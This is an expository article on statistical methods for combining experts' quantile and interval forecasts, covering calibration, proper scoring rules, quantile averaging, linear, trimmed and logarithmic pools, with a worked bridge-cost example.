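# Pooling interval and quantile forecasts from experts who disagree

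## What does an expert's quantile or interval forecast say, and how is it judged?

Forecast pooling combines several forecasts of one unknown quantity, made by people or statistical models, into a single forecast. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea at least to Francis Galton, who found at a 1906 ox-weighing competition that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's weight. Bates and Granger popularised the idea in 1969, and most early research, like Galton's, combined single-number forecasts.

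Decision makers often ask experts for a range as well as a single number, because the range indicates how wrong the number might be. Ranges are harder to combine than single numbers, because experts can disagree about both where the quantity lies and how uncertain it is. An analyst can average the experts' values at each percentile (quantile averaging), average their probabilities (the linear pool), multiply their probability densities (the logarithmic pool), or weight the experts by how well they answer test questions (the classical model). Choosing among these methods requires knowing what the experts' numbers mean and how to judge them.

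### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

Suppose expert A believes that the final cost of a bridge, in millions of dollars, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The cumulative distribution function, F(x), gives the probability that A assigns to a cost of x or less. It rises from near 0 towards 1 as x increases, reaching 0.05 at a cost of 6.7, 0.5 at 10 and 0.95 at 13.3.

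The same curve gives the quantile function when read the other way, from a probability on the vertical axis to a cost on the horizontal axis. A's 95% quantile is 13.3, meaning A thinks there is a 95% chance that the bridge will cost less than that. An interval is a pair of quantiles. A's central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile, 6.7, to the 95% quantile, 13.3, leaving a 5% chance on either side.

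Expert B also has a normal distribution in mind, with mean 16 and standard deviation 4, so B's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 9.4, 16 and 22.6. The two intervals overlap between 9.4 and 13.3, which makes the experts look closer than they are. B thinks there is a 50% chance that the cost will be above 16, while A puts the chance at about 1 in 740.

### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. The usual check for intervals is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome, which should be about 90% over many 90% intervals. *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators* (Han and Budescu, 2019) gives the example of a judge who states 90% intervals for ten stock prices and captures eight, a hit rate of 80%. Intervals are overconfident if they are too narrow for the errors people make, and underconfident if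 they are too wide. Suppose A's forecasts are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 4 instead of the 2 that A's intervals assume. A's 90% intervals would then contain the outcome only 59% of the time.

Coverage hides some faults, such as misses that all fall on the same side. A fuller check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome y lands. If the bridge costs 12, the outcome lands at A's 84th percentile and at B's 16th. The analyst draws a histogram of these percentiles over many forecasts. It is flat for a calibrated forecaster, because a tenth of outcomes should land in each tenth of the distribution. According to Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, a U shape often means the distributions are too narrow, a hump means they are too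 wide, and a triangle means they are biased.

People's intervals are mostly too narrow, but the error depends on the confidence level requested. Han and Budescu reanalysed an experiment in which 63 accounting students saw a year of prices for 40 real but unnamed stocks and forecast each price three months ahead. The students' 50% intervals were too wide, their 70% intervals about right and their 90% intervals too narrow. Other studies found that people give much the same range whether asked for a 50% or an 80% interval, possibly in part because each participant stated intervals at only one level and had no other level for comparison. Before pooling, an analyst should check whether an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time.

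### Sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated and still not be very useful. Gneiting and his co-authors showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster saw μ and stated the correct distribution. The "climatological" forecaster, like someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather from the long-run record, never saw μ and always stated a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Two other forecasters saw μ but distorted it. The "unfocused" forecaster mixed the correct distribution with one centred one unit away, and "Hamill's" forecaster used one of three flawed forecasting methods, chosen at random each round.

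| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The coverage figures barely differ and all four PIT histograms are close to flat, but the widths differ. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and one can measure it before the outcome is known. The three statisticians advise maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a narrow range that keeps missing the outcome does more harm than a wide, vague one that covers it.

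The ideal and climatological forecasters are both calibrated, but the ideal forecaster knows more. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts of different sharpness differ only in the information behind them. If A and B both had long calibrated records, A's narrower ranges would be a sign that A knows more about bridges.

Mitchell and Wallis criticized this advice in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objecting that the simulation has unrealistic features, and some forecasters do not accept that sharpness needs to be a separate criterion. A flat histogram is also too weak a condition to justify the advice by itself, since Gneiting and colleagues themselves constructed forecasts that meet it and are sharper than the true distributions. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) resolves much of this by showing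 that, for forecasts calibrated in a stricter sense, conditional on the forecast itself, seeking the lowest loss is equivalent to seeking the greatest sharpness.

### Scores for quantiles and intervals

The loss in question is a score that depends on calibration and sharpness together. For a single quantile, the standard choice is the pinball loss. If a forecaster states x as the quantile at level q, and the outcome is y, then

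loss = q × (y − x) when y is at or above x,
loss = (1 − q) × (x − y) when y is below x.

Suppose the bridge costs 14. A's 95% quantile of 13.3 was 0.7 too low, so A's loss is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. B's 95% quantile of 22.6 was 8.6 above the outcome, but a 95% quantile should lie above most outcomes, so B's loss is 0.05 × 8.6 = 0.43.

These unequal weights give forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster raises x by a tiny amount d, the loss grows by (1 − q)d when the outcome falls below x, which has probability F(x), and shrinks by qd when it falls above. The expected effects balance when (1 − q)F(x) = q(1 − F(x)), which happens exactly when F(x) = q. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they believe, which makes the score proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as proper if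 no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Many sensible-looking measures fail the test. A forecaster can get a 90% hit rate on ten 90% intervals by making nine of them absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a criterion that adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the forecast's variance. Under it, A expects a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8 for an honest report but only 4 + 0 = 4 for claiming to be certain that the cost will be 10, so paying experts by this criterion would reward overconfidence.

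The interval score extends the pinball loss to a pair of quantiles. For a central interval from l to u that should miss with probability α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score. With the bridge at 14, A's score is 6.6 + 20 × 0.7 = 20.6. B's interval contains 14, so B's score is its width, 13.2. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so it is proper for the same reason. Han and Budescu's "Q score" is this score on another scale with the sign reversed.

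The interval score can also rank forecasters correctly when coverage and average width would not. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series that is calm at some times and volatile at others, and compared three ways of setting 95% intervals, all with coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. Intervals from the true distribution at each step had an average width of 4.00 and an average score of 9.55. A method designed to minimize average width reduced it to 3.79 by shrinking the interval to a point when the series was most volatile, which is when a user most needs a range. Its score was worse, at 10.64. The third method used one fixed interval throughout and did worst, with a width of 5.45 and a score of 16.09.

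### The continuous ranked probability score

An expert who states a whole distribution has stated a quantile at every level, so we can compute the pinball loss at every level. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average of those losses over all levels from 0 to 1. Equivalently, it is the squared difference between the expert's cumulative distribution function F(x) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over x. Some papers include the factor of 2 in the quantile score itself, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) does, so published scores can differ by a factor of two purely because of this convention.

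A forecaster who is certain of 10 has every quantile at 10. If the outcome is 14, the pinball loss at level q is 4q, the average over all levels is 2, and the CRPS is 4, the plain absolute error. A's distribution has the same centre but admits some doubt, and its CRPS is 2.91. For a normal distribution there is a formula: with z = (y − mean)/standard deviation, φ the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative function,

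CRPS = standard deviation × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

| | A, outcome 12 | B, outcome 12 | A, outcome 14 | B, outcome 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss at 95% | 0.065 | 0.53 | 0.665 | 0.43 |
| Interval score, 90% | 6.6 | 13.2 | 20.6 | 13.2 |
| CRPS | 1.20 | 2.41 | 2.91 | 1.33 |

If the bridge costs 12, the outcome is one standard deviation from each expert's mean, and B's CRPS is twice A's only because B's distribution is twice as wide. If it costs 14, B has the better score. One bridge is too little evidence to rank the experts, so analysts average scores over many questions first.

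Experts rarely state a whole distribution. Teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, reported a median and 11 central intervals, which together give 23 quantiles. Bracher and colleagues show that a weighted average of the interval scores closely approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

The CRPS is not very sensitive to the tails of a forecast. As *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) points out, the pinball loss vanishes at levels 0 and 1, so extreme quantiles hardly affect the total. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, penalises a forecaster much more heavily for treating the outcome as nearly impossible. The two approaches can therefore rank forecasts differently. For an outcome of 190, Bracher and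 colleagues compare a forecast with mean 60 and standard deviation 31 with a sharper one with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The logarithmic score favours the wider forecast, while the weighted interval score favours the sharper one, whose quantiles lay closer to 190. Closeness is probably the better guide for someone ordering hospital beds, but the case for the logarithmic score is stronger if the main fear is a single disastrous miss.

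### Why experts disagree

A's and B's distributions cannot both be the final forecast for the bridge. According to Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), the ideal is to pool what the experts know (their data, expertise, theories and assumptions) and issue one forecast from all of it. This is rarely possible, because companies keep data secret and experts cannot fully explain their intuitions. The analyst has only the two distributions and has to judge why they differ.

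Forecasts may differ because the experts have different evidence. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the question of how likely two heads are. A forecaster who has seen nothing answers 0.25. One who has seen the first toss answers 0 or 0.5. The two disagree in every round, and neither is making a mistake. But if the first toss was tails, averaging their answers gives a probability of 0.125 to something impossible. When experts differ because of their evidence, a pool should combine that evidence, and the result may well be narrower than any one expert's range. Evidence can also need combining when experts agree. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) gives the example of a patient with two predictions of 0.9 based on very different information. Their mean is 0.9, although the two separate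 grounds for confidence would seem to justify a higher probability.

The experts may also share the same evidence but hold different models of the world. Expert A may think that modern contracts keep costs down, while expert B thinks that bridges always overrun their budgets. If at most one of them is right, neither range includes the chance that the expert's own theory is false. The pooled forecast should then allow for both theories, which makes it wider than a typical expert's forecast and may give it two peaks.

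The disagreement may instead come from noise or bias. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster relies on a coin toss. It tends to cancel in an average, so there is little reason to widen the pooled range by the gap between the experts. Bias is a systematic error in one direction. Averaging removes it only when experts' biases run in opposite directions. A bias the whole panel shares calls for recalibration, a correction fitted to past errors.

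The evidence on which cause dominates is mixed. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, built a pool that assumes forecasts differ only because forecasters use different information. It beat averages and other pools that treat the differences as measurement error, both on forecasts of political events and on 416 students' guesses of people's weights from photographs. The students all saw the same pictures, so "different information" here includes different use of the same evidence. Yet the 2021 study, with data from a four-year forecasting tournament, found that training, teamwork and the tracking of talent all improved forecasts mainly by cutting noise. These results are compatible, because good forecasters may differ from poor ones for one reason and from each other for another. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom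 Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, which suggests that it leaves much of the experts' separate evidence unused.

For the bridge, one could defend a pooled 90% range that is narrower than A's width of 6.6, about 9.9 wide (the average of the two experts' widths), or wide enough to cover most of the distance from 6.7 to 22.6. The experts' quantiles alone are not enough to choose among these or to decide whether the experts' disagreement should widen the pooled range.

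## What do quantile averaging and the linear pool do to the same two forecasts?

Quantile averaging and the linear pool are both plain averages, taken in different directions. On a graph of A's and B's cumulative distribution functions, with the cost of the bridge on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, A's curve lies to the left of B's at every realistic cost. Quantile averaging takes the point halfway between the two curves' costs at each probability, while the linear pool takes the point halfway between their probabilities at each cost. Each method produces a new curve, and some papers call the two methods horizontal and vertical averaging because of the direction in which they average.

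Let Fi(x) be the probability that expert i gives to a value of x or less, let Qi(u) be expert i's quantile at level u, and let the weights w1 to wn be non-negative and add up to 1. Then

quantile average: Q(u) = w1 × Q1(u) + … + wn × Qn(u),
linear pool: F(x) = w1 × F1(x) + … + wn × Fn(x).

The same two results can be computed from simulated outcomes. Suppose A and B each supply 1,000 simulated costs. Combining all 2,000 into one sample gives the equal-weight linear pool. Sorting each expert's costs, then averaging A's lowest with B's lowest, A's second lowest with B's second lowest, and so on, gives the quantile average.

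Stone proposed the linear pool in 1961 for a group that must make a joint decision and agrees on how good each outcome would be, but not on the probabilities. An earlier rule of Savage's considered which opinions the group contained but not how many members held each one. A linear pool with equal weights takes those numbers into account. Quantile averaging is older. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the biologist Vincent in 1912, hence the name Vincentization.

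### Working through the bridge forecasts

Quantile averaging gives a 5% quantile of (6.7 + 9.4)/2 = 8.1, a median of (10 + 16)/2 = 13 and a 95% quantile of (13.3 + 22.6)/2 = 17.9.

The linear pool's quantiles are the costs at which the average of A's and B's cumulative probabilities reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so the analyst has to search for them. At a cost of 7.26, A's cumulative probability is 0.085 and B's is 0.014, which average to about 0.05, so the pool's 5% quantile is about 7.3. At 12, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16, so the median is 12. At 21.1, A's is practically 1 and B's is 0.90, so the pool's 95% quantile is 21.1.

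| | 5% | 50% | 95% | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 6.7 | 10 | 13.3 | 10 | 2 |
| Expert B | 9.4 | 16 | 22.6 | 16 | 4 |
| Quantile average | 8.1 | 13 | 17.9 | 13 | 3 |
| Linear pool | 7.3 | 12 | 21.1 | 13 | 4.4 |

The quantile average's 90% interval is 9.9 wide, exactly the average of the experts' widths. The linear pool's is 13.9 wide, wider than even B's.

Both pools have a mean of 13, and the two methods give equal means for any set of experts. A distribution's mean is the average of its quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1, so averaging the experts' quantiles also averages their means. The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for every possible cost, so its mean is also the average of their means.

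The medians differ because A is more confident than B. A sees a 93% chance that the cost will be 13 or less, and B sees a 23% chance. The linear pool averages these to 58%, so its median is below 13. For two normal forecasts with equal weights, the linear pool's median is an average of the experts' medians with weights inversely proportional to their standard deviations: (4 × 10 + 2 × 16)/6 = 12. A quantile average counts the two medians equally, but a linear pool gives the more confident expert more influence over the centre, whether or not the confidence is deserved.

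### How wide each pool is

The linear pool's variance (the square of its standard deviation) follows from one identity: for any distribution, the mean of the squared value equals the variance plus the square of the mean. For A this is 4 + 100 = 104 and for B it is 16 + 256 = 272, so for the pool it is 188. Subtracting the square of the pool's mean, 169, leaves a variance of 19 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The same steps with symbols give

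variance of the linear pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

Here the two parts are 10 and 9. The second is the experts' disagreement about the centre, and the pooled spread includes all of it.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, derives the corresponding law for the quantile average. Draw a random level u between 0 and 1, read off both experts' quantiles at that level, and average them. If u is 0.9, the draw combines A's 90% quantile with B's. The result follows the quantile average's distribution, so its variance is the variance of an average of two quantities that always rise and fall together:

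variance of the quantile average = (A's variance + B's variance + 2 × their covariance)/4.

Moving B's whole distribution up or down changes neither the variances nor the covariance, so the distance between the experts doesn't affect the quantile average's variance. The covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations, 2 × 4 = 8, and it equals that product when the two distributions have the same shape, as two normals do. The quantile average's variance is then (4 + 16 + 16)/4 = 9, and its standard deviation is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the quantile average's variance is never above the experts' average variance, which is 10 here. The two are equal only if the experts' distributions have the same shape and spread.

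When the two forecasts have different shapes, their quantile average is narrower still. Cooke's example pairs a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with its tenth power. The two always rise together, but their correlation is only 0.66. When both are rescaled to a variance of 1, their quantile average has a variance of 0.83.

When all the forecasts have the same shape, the standard deviation of the quantile average is the average of their standard deviations. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give a misleading formula for this case, listing the variance as the average of the forecasts' variances. Their own example correctly averages normals with standard deviations of 10 and 5 to get a standard deviation of 7.5, and hence a variance of 56.25, whereas the formula would give 62.5.

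If B had expected the bridge to cost 40, with the same standard deviation of 4, the linear pool's standard deviation would rise to 15.3. The quantile average's would stay at 3, because it doesn't depend on the distance between the two experts' means. Its 90% interval would run from 20.1 to 29.9, a range to which A gives almost no probability and B gives 0.6%.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved in general that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. Lower variance does not guarantee a narrower interval at every level, though. If A and B both had a mean of 10 and kept their standard deviations of 2 and 4, the linear pool's 90% interval would be wider than the quantile average's (10.5 against 9.9), but its 50% interval would be narrower (3.7 against 4.0), because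 a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution has a sharp peak and long tails.

### Densities, tails and humps

The linear pool's density at each cost is the average of the experts' densities there. The quantile average's density is a harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of reciprocals, as Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, showed by differentiating the definition. The slope of a quantile function at level u is 1 divided by the density at that quantile: where outcomes are densely packed, a small step in cost uses up a lot of probability. Averaging the quantile functions averages their slopes, so with f for the pooled density and equal weights,

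1/f(Q(u)) = average over the experts of 1/fi(Qi(u)).

At the median, A's density is 0.199 and B's is 0.100. Their harmonic mean is 0.133, which is the peak height of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The formula combines A's density at a cost of 10 with B's at a cost of 16, their respective medians, and assigns the result to a cost of 13, so it never compares the experts' densities at the same cost.

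Harmonic means lean heavily towards the smallest number. Cooke gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, whose ordinary average is 0.5 and whose harmonic mean is 0.0198. This matters most in the tails. B gives a 1.2% chance that the bridge will cost more than 25, and A gives practically none. The linear pool halves B's figure to 0.6%, or about 1 in 160, while the quantile average gives about 1 in 32,000. Fakoor and colleagues prove more generally that, for two forecasts, the linear pool's tail shrinks at the same rate as the heavier of the experts' tails, while the quantile average's tail becomes negligible by comparison, provided that the heavier tail meets a condition that normal distributions satisfy. If one expert on a panel warns of a disaster that the others dismiss, the quantile average will give it almost no probability.

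Quantile averaging keeps a shape that the experts' forecasts share. Two normal distributions differ only in their centre m and scale s, so the quantile of each at level u is m + s × L(u), where L is the same function for both. Averaging the two quantiles gives an expression of the same form, with the average centre and the average scale. The same is true of any location-scale family, meaning a family whose members differ only in centre and scale. In *Vincentization Revisited*, Genest (1992) showed that among rules that compute each pooled quantile from the experts' quantiles at that same level, only quantile averaging always preserves the common shape.

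A linear pool of normals is not normal. The bridge pool has a single peak near 10, with a shoulder on the right where B's distribution overlaps A's upper tail. If B's mean were 20 instead of 16, the pool would have two peaks, one near each expert's mean, with a dip between them. The quantile average would be a single bell curve centred on 15, where the pool dips.

Fakoor and colleagues see preserving the shape as a benefit or a drawback, depending on why the forecasts are normal. If costs really follow a bell curve, the pooled forecast should too. If the experts or models used a bell curve only for convenience, quantile averaging carries that assumption into the pooled forecast.

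### What each rule assumes about disagreement

An analyst who uses a linear pool assumes that one of the experts' distributions is true, without knowing which. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret the weight on each forecast as the probability that it is the true one. For the bridge, this amounts to tossing a coin to decide whether A or B is right, then drawing a cost from that expert's distribution. An analyst who averages quantiles treats every forecast as a noisy reading of one true distribution. The gap between A's 10 and B's 16 is then noise, like the difference between two thermometers' readings, and should not widen the final range.

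The linear pool is easiest to defend when the experts hold different theories, as when A trusts modern contracts and B expects every bridge to overrun. In that case, a cost of 13 isn't especially likely just because it is halfway between their forecasts. If both theories are false, even the linear pool may be too narrow, but it still gives some probability to what each theory predicts.

Treating the experts' disagreement as noise makes most sense when they have similar evidence and methods, and differ through slips of judgment or rough rounding. Their average stated uncertainty is then a natural estimate of the spread. Quantile averaging can also do better when the individual forecasts have large biases. In that case, according to Wang and colleagues, Busetti (2017) found that it beat both the linear pool and the logarithmic pool.

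Cooke warns against quantile averaging for expert panels because it made the pooled forecast overconfident in more than half of the 49 he examined, but he recommends it for interpolation. Suppose experts have given distributions for how widely a plume of pollutant will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and the analyst needs one for 15 km. Uncertainty normally grows with distance, so the 15 km distribution should be less uncertain than the 20 km one. A linear pool of the two can easily be more uncertain than the 20 km one, because it treats the variance between their means as disagreement, even though the means describe different places. Quantile averaging gives an intermediate centre and spread.

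Bamber and Aspinall pooled experts' forecasts of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level between 2010 and 2100, and obtained a 95% quantile of 84 cm. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the experts had diverged strongly and that this lack of consensus should be an integral part of the analysis. Cooke lists their paper among the uses of quantile averaging. Quantile averaging is a poor choice if the pooled range is meant to show how far apart the experts are, because that distance has no effect on the variance of the pooled forecast.

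### Which pool is closest to the experts?

Another argument for the linear pool makes no assumption about why experts disagree. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, asks which single forecast is closest, on average, to all the experts' forecasts. The distance from an expert to a candidate forecast is the extra penalty the expert would expect from reporting the candidate instead of their own forecast. With the CRPS as the penalty, this distance is the squared vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, added up over all values. At each value, the mean of the experts' cumulative probabilities has the smallest average squared gap from them. The linear pool takes that mean at every value, so no other forecast is closer. Krüger proves the same for every kernel score, which include the CRPS, the squared error and the Brier score (the squared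 error of stated probabilities). The logarithmic score is not a kernel score, and measuring distance with it can make the logarithmic pool the closest forecast instead.

This is a good reason to use the linear pool to summarise what a panel collectively thinks. It is a weaker reason to expect the pool to be accurate, because the result depends on measuring distance vertically. If distance is the squared horizontal gap between the curves, the same argument shows that the quantile average is the most central. Taylor and Meng's *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) accordingly describes both pools as barycentres, or centres of gravity, of the experts' forecasts.

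Krüger also shows that, under any kernel score, the linear pool's penalty equals the average of the experts' penalties minus a measure of their disagreement that does not depend on the outcome. For the bridge, this reduction is 0.75 under the CRPS. Taylor and Meng prove that the quantile average's CRPS is also never worse than the experts' average CRPS, but the improvement varies with the outcome.

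| Final cost | Average of the experts' CRPS | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| 14 | 2.12 | 1.37 | 0.83 |
| 18 | 4.10 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| 22 | 7.42 | 6.68 | 7.31 |

Quantile averaging does better than the linear pool if the bridge costs between about 11.2 and 17.6, and worse otherwise. It therefore makes sense if you expect the truth to lie between the experts' forecasts. If the bridge costs 22, quantile averaging does barely better than picking one of the experts at random.

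### Medians, trimmed pools and angles

Several rules give results between these two, or limit the influence of extreme forecasts. The simplest uses the median of the experts' values instead of the mean. With this rule, an analyst does not have to choose between averaging horizontally and vertically under certain conditions. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora and colleagues, 2013) showed that the median of the quantiles and the median of the probabilities then give the same distribution. An odd number of experts is enough if their curves rise without flat stretches. Suppose there are three experts, and consider a cost x and a level u. The median of their probabilities at x is at least u exactly when two or more of them put a probability of at least u on costs up to x. Those are the experts whose u-quantile is at or below x, so this is also exactly when the median of the three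 u-quantiles is at or below x, and the two medians give the same curve.

Suppose a third expert, C, joins the panel with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 9.7, 13 and 16.3. The median of the three experts' 5% quantiles is B's 9.4, while the medians at 50% and 95% are both C's. The median forecast therefore takes each quantile from whichever expert is in the middle at that level. It is also robust to an extreme forecast. If B's mean jumped to 40, the median forecast would become C's, whereas the means of the linear pool and the quantile average would both rise by 8. A drawback is that the mean of the median forecast need not equal the average of the experts' means.

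Trimmed pools are a compromise between the median and the linear pool. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) proposes two versions. Exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value, or the experts with the highest and lowest means, and averages the rest. This narrows the pool, and the paper recommends it when the experts' means are so scattered that the linear pool is too wide. Interior trimming drops the middle forecasts, which widens the pool. The paper suggests it when the experts are overconfident and so close together that even the linear pool is too narrow. With only three experts, exterior trimming at each value leaves one probability, the median.

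| A, B and C pooled by | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.7 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| Interior-trimmed pool | 7.4 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| Quantile average | 8.6 | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| Median (exterior-trimmed pool) | 9.4 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

Howerton and colleagues note that trimming one forecast discards 20% of the information in a panel of five but only 2% in a panel of 50, so removing the middle forecast from three is drastic.

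In Taylor and Meng's angular averaging, the analyst draws a line that falls from left to right across the graph, finds where it crosses each expert's curve, and marks the average of the crossing points. Repeating this with parallel lines traces out the pooled curve. The lines must slope downward to ensure that each one crosses an expert's rising curve only once. One such line crosses A's curve at a cost of 11, where A's probability is 0.69, and B's curve at a cost of 15, where B's probability is 0.40. The midpoint gives a pooled probability of 0.55 that the cost will be 13 or less, compared with 0.50 from quantile averaging and 0.58 from the linear pool.

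Averaging the experts' distributions along a flat line gives quantile averaging, and averaging along a vertical line gives the linear pool. At every angle, the pooled mean is the average of the experts' means, and the variance never exceeds the linear pool's. If the experts' distributions share one symmetric, single-peaked shape and one spread, the variance rises steadily as the line steepens, so an analyst can choose the angle whose spread best fits past errors. The angle is meaningful only once the analyst fixes the scale of the horizontal axis, because switching from millions to thousands of dollars would change the slopes. Taylor and Meng rescale the axis to unit length.

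Fakoor and colleagues instead let each expert's weight in the quantile average vary with the level, so that an expert with a good record on rare events can get more weight in the tails. The pooled quantiles may then be out of order, with a 90% quantile above the 95% one. Sorting them fixes this and never worsens the total pinball loss.

*Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* (Yu, Taylor and Meng) lets the angle of averaging vary across the distribution. The lines along which it averages fan out from one or more fixed points. Averaging horizontally in the tails and vertically in the centre can produce a forecast sharper than the quantile average, and the reverse can produce one more spread out than the linear pool. The analyst needs past forecasts and outcomes to place the fixed points, just as they would to choose a single angle, and a panel that meets once to forecast the cost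 of one bridge has no such record.

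## What does the logarithmic pool assume?

The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probability densities, whereas the linear pool adds them. At each value, the analyst raises every expert's density to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the curve so that the total probability is 1:

f(x) = c × f1(x)^w1 × … × fn(x)^wn.

If the weights are equal and add up to 1, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the densities, rescaled by the constant c. In their survey *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) traced the rule to a 1972 manuscript by Michael Bacharach, who credited Peter Hammond. According to Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, no copy of either man's text seems to survive.

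### Two normal forecasts

The logarithm of a normal density with mean m and standard deviation s is −(x − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant. This is a parabola, and a weighted sum of parabolas is another parabola, so a logarithmic pool of normal forecasts is also normal. Collecting the x² and x terms gives its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and its mean:

precision = w1/s1² + … + wn/sn²,
mean = (w1 × m1/s1² + … + wn × mn/sn²) / precision.

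For the bridge, A's precision is 1/4 and B's is 1/16. With weights of one half each, the pool's precision is 0.156, so its standard deviation is 2.5, and its mean is (1.25 + 0.5)/0.156 = 11.2. Giving each a weight of one multiplies the two densities, which doubles the pool's precision and leaves its mean unchanged.

| | 5% | 50% | 95% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, weights of ½ | 7.0 | 11.2 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
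| Logarithmic pool, weights of 1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Quantile average | 8.1 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 3.0 |
| Linear pool | 7.3 | 12.0 | 21.1 | 4.4 |

A has four times B's precision and so counts four times as much towards the mean. Wallis sees this as an advantage, because weighting forecasts by their precision gives a more efficient central estimate than a plain average. That advantage depends on the stated precisions being accurate. If A's range is narrow only because A is overconfident, the logarithmic pool gives that mistake more influence than either of the other rules does.

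As with quantile averaging, the distance between the experts' means doesn't affect the width of the pooled interval. If B's mean were 40, the pool's standard deviation would still be 2.5 and its 90% interval would run from 11.8 to 20.2. B gives that range a probability of less than one in a million. When normal forecasts have the same standard deviation and the weights add up to 1, the logarithmic pool and quantile averaging give the same result.

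### What the sum of the weights means

Suppose A and B had given identical forecasts, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Weights of one half each would return that forecast unchanged, while weights of 1 each would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4. The right choice depends on where the forecasts came from. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, contrast two extreme cases. If the experts all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, a unanimous panel has no reason to change its forecast, and the weights should add up to 1. If each expert has private information, the group knows more than any of its members, and the analyst should multiply the densities, which means giving each a weight of 1.

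*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the weights in terms of evidence. When the weights add up to 1, the pool is the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is as strong as the experts' average. When each expert has a weight of 1, the pool adds their evidence together.

An analyst who adds up evidence must avoid counting the experts' common starting point more than once. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, give the formula for n experts who share a prior, f0, and whose separate evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed:

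f(x) = c × f0(x)^(1−n) × f1(x) × … × fn(x).

Multiplying the densities without this correction assumes a flat prior. Suppose that A and B both started from a record of past bridges with a mean cost of 16 and a standard deviation of 5. B's forecast is still close to that record, so B has added little evidence. Dividing the product once by the record's density gives a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1.9, close to A's own forecast.

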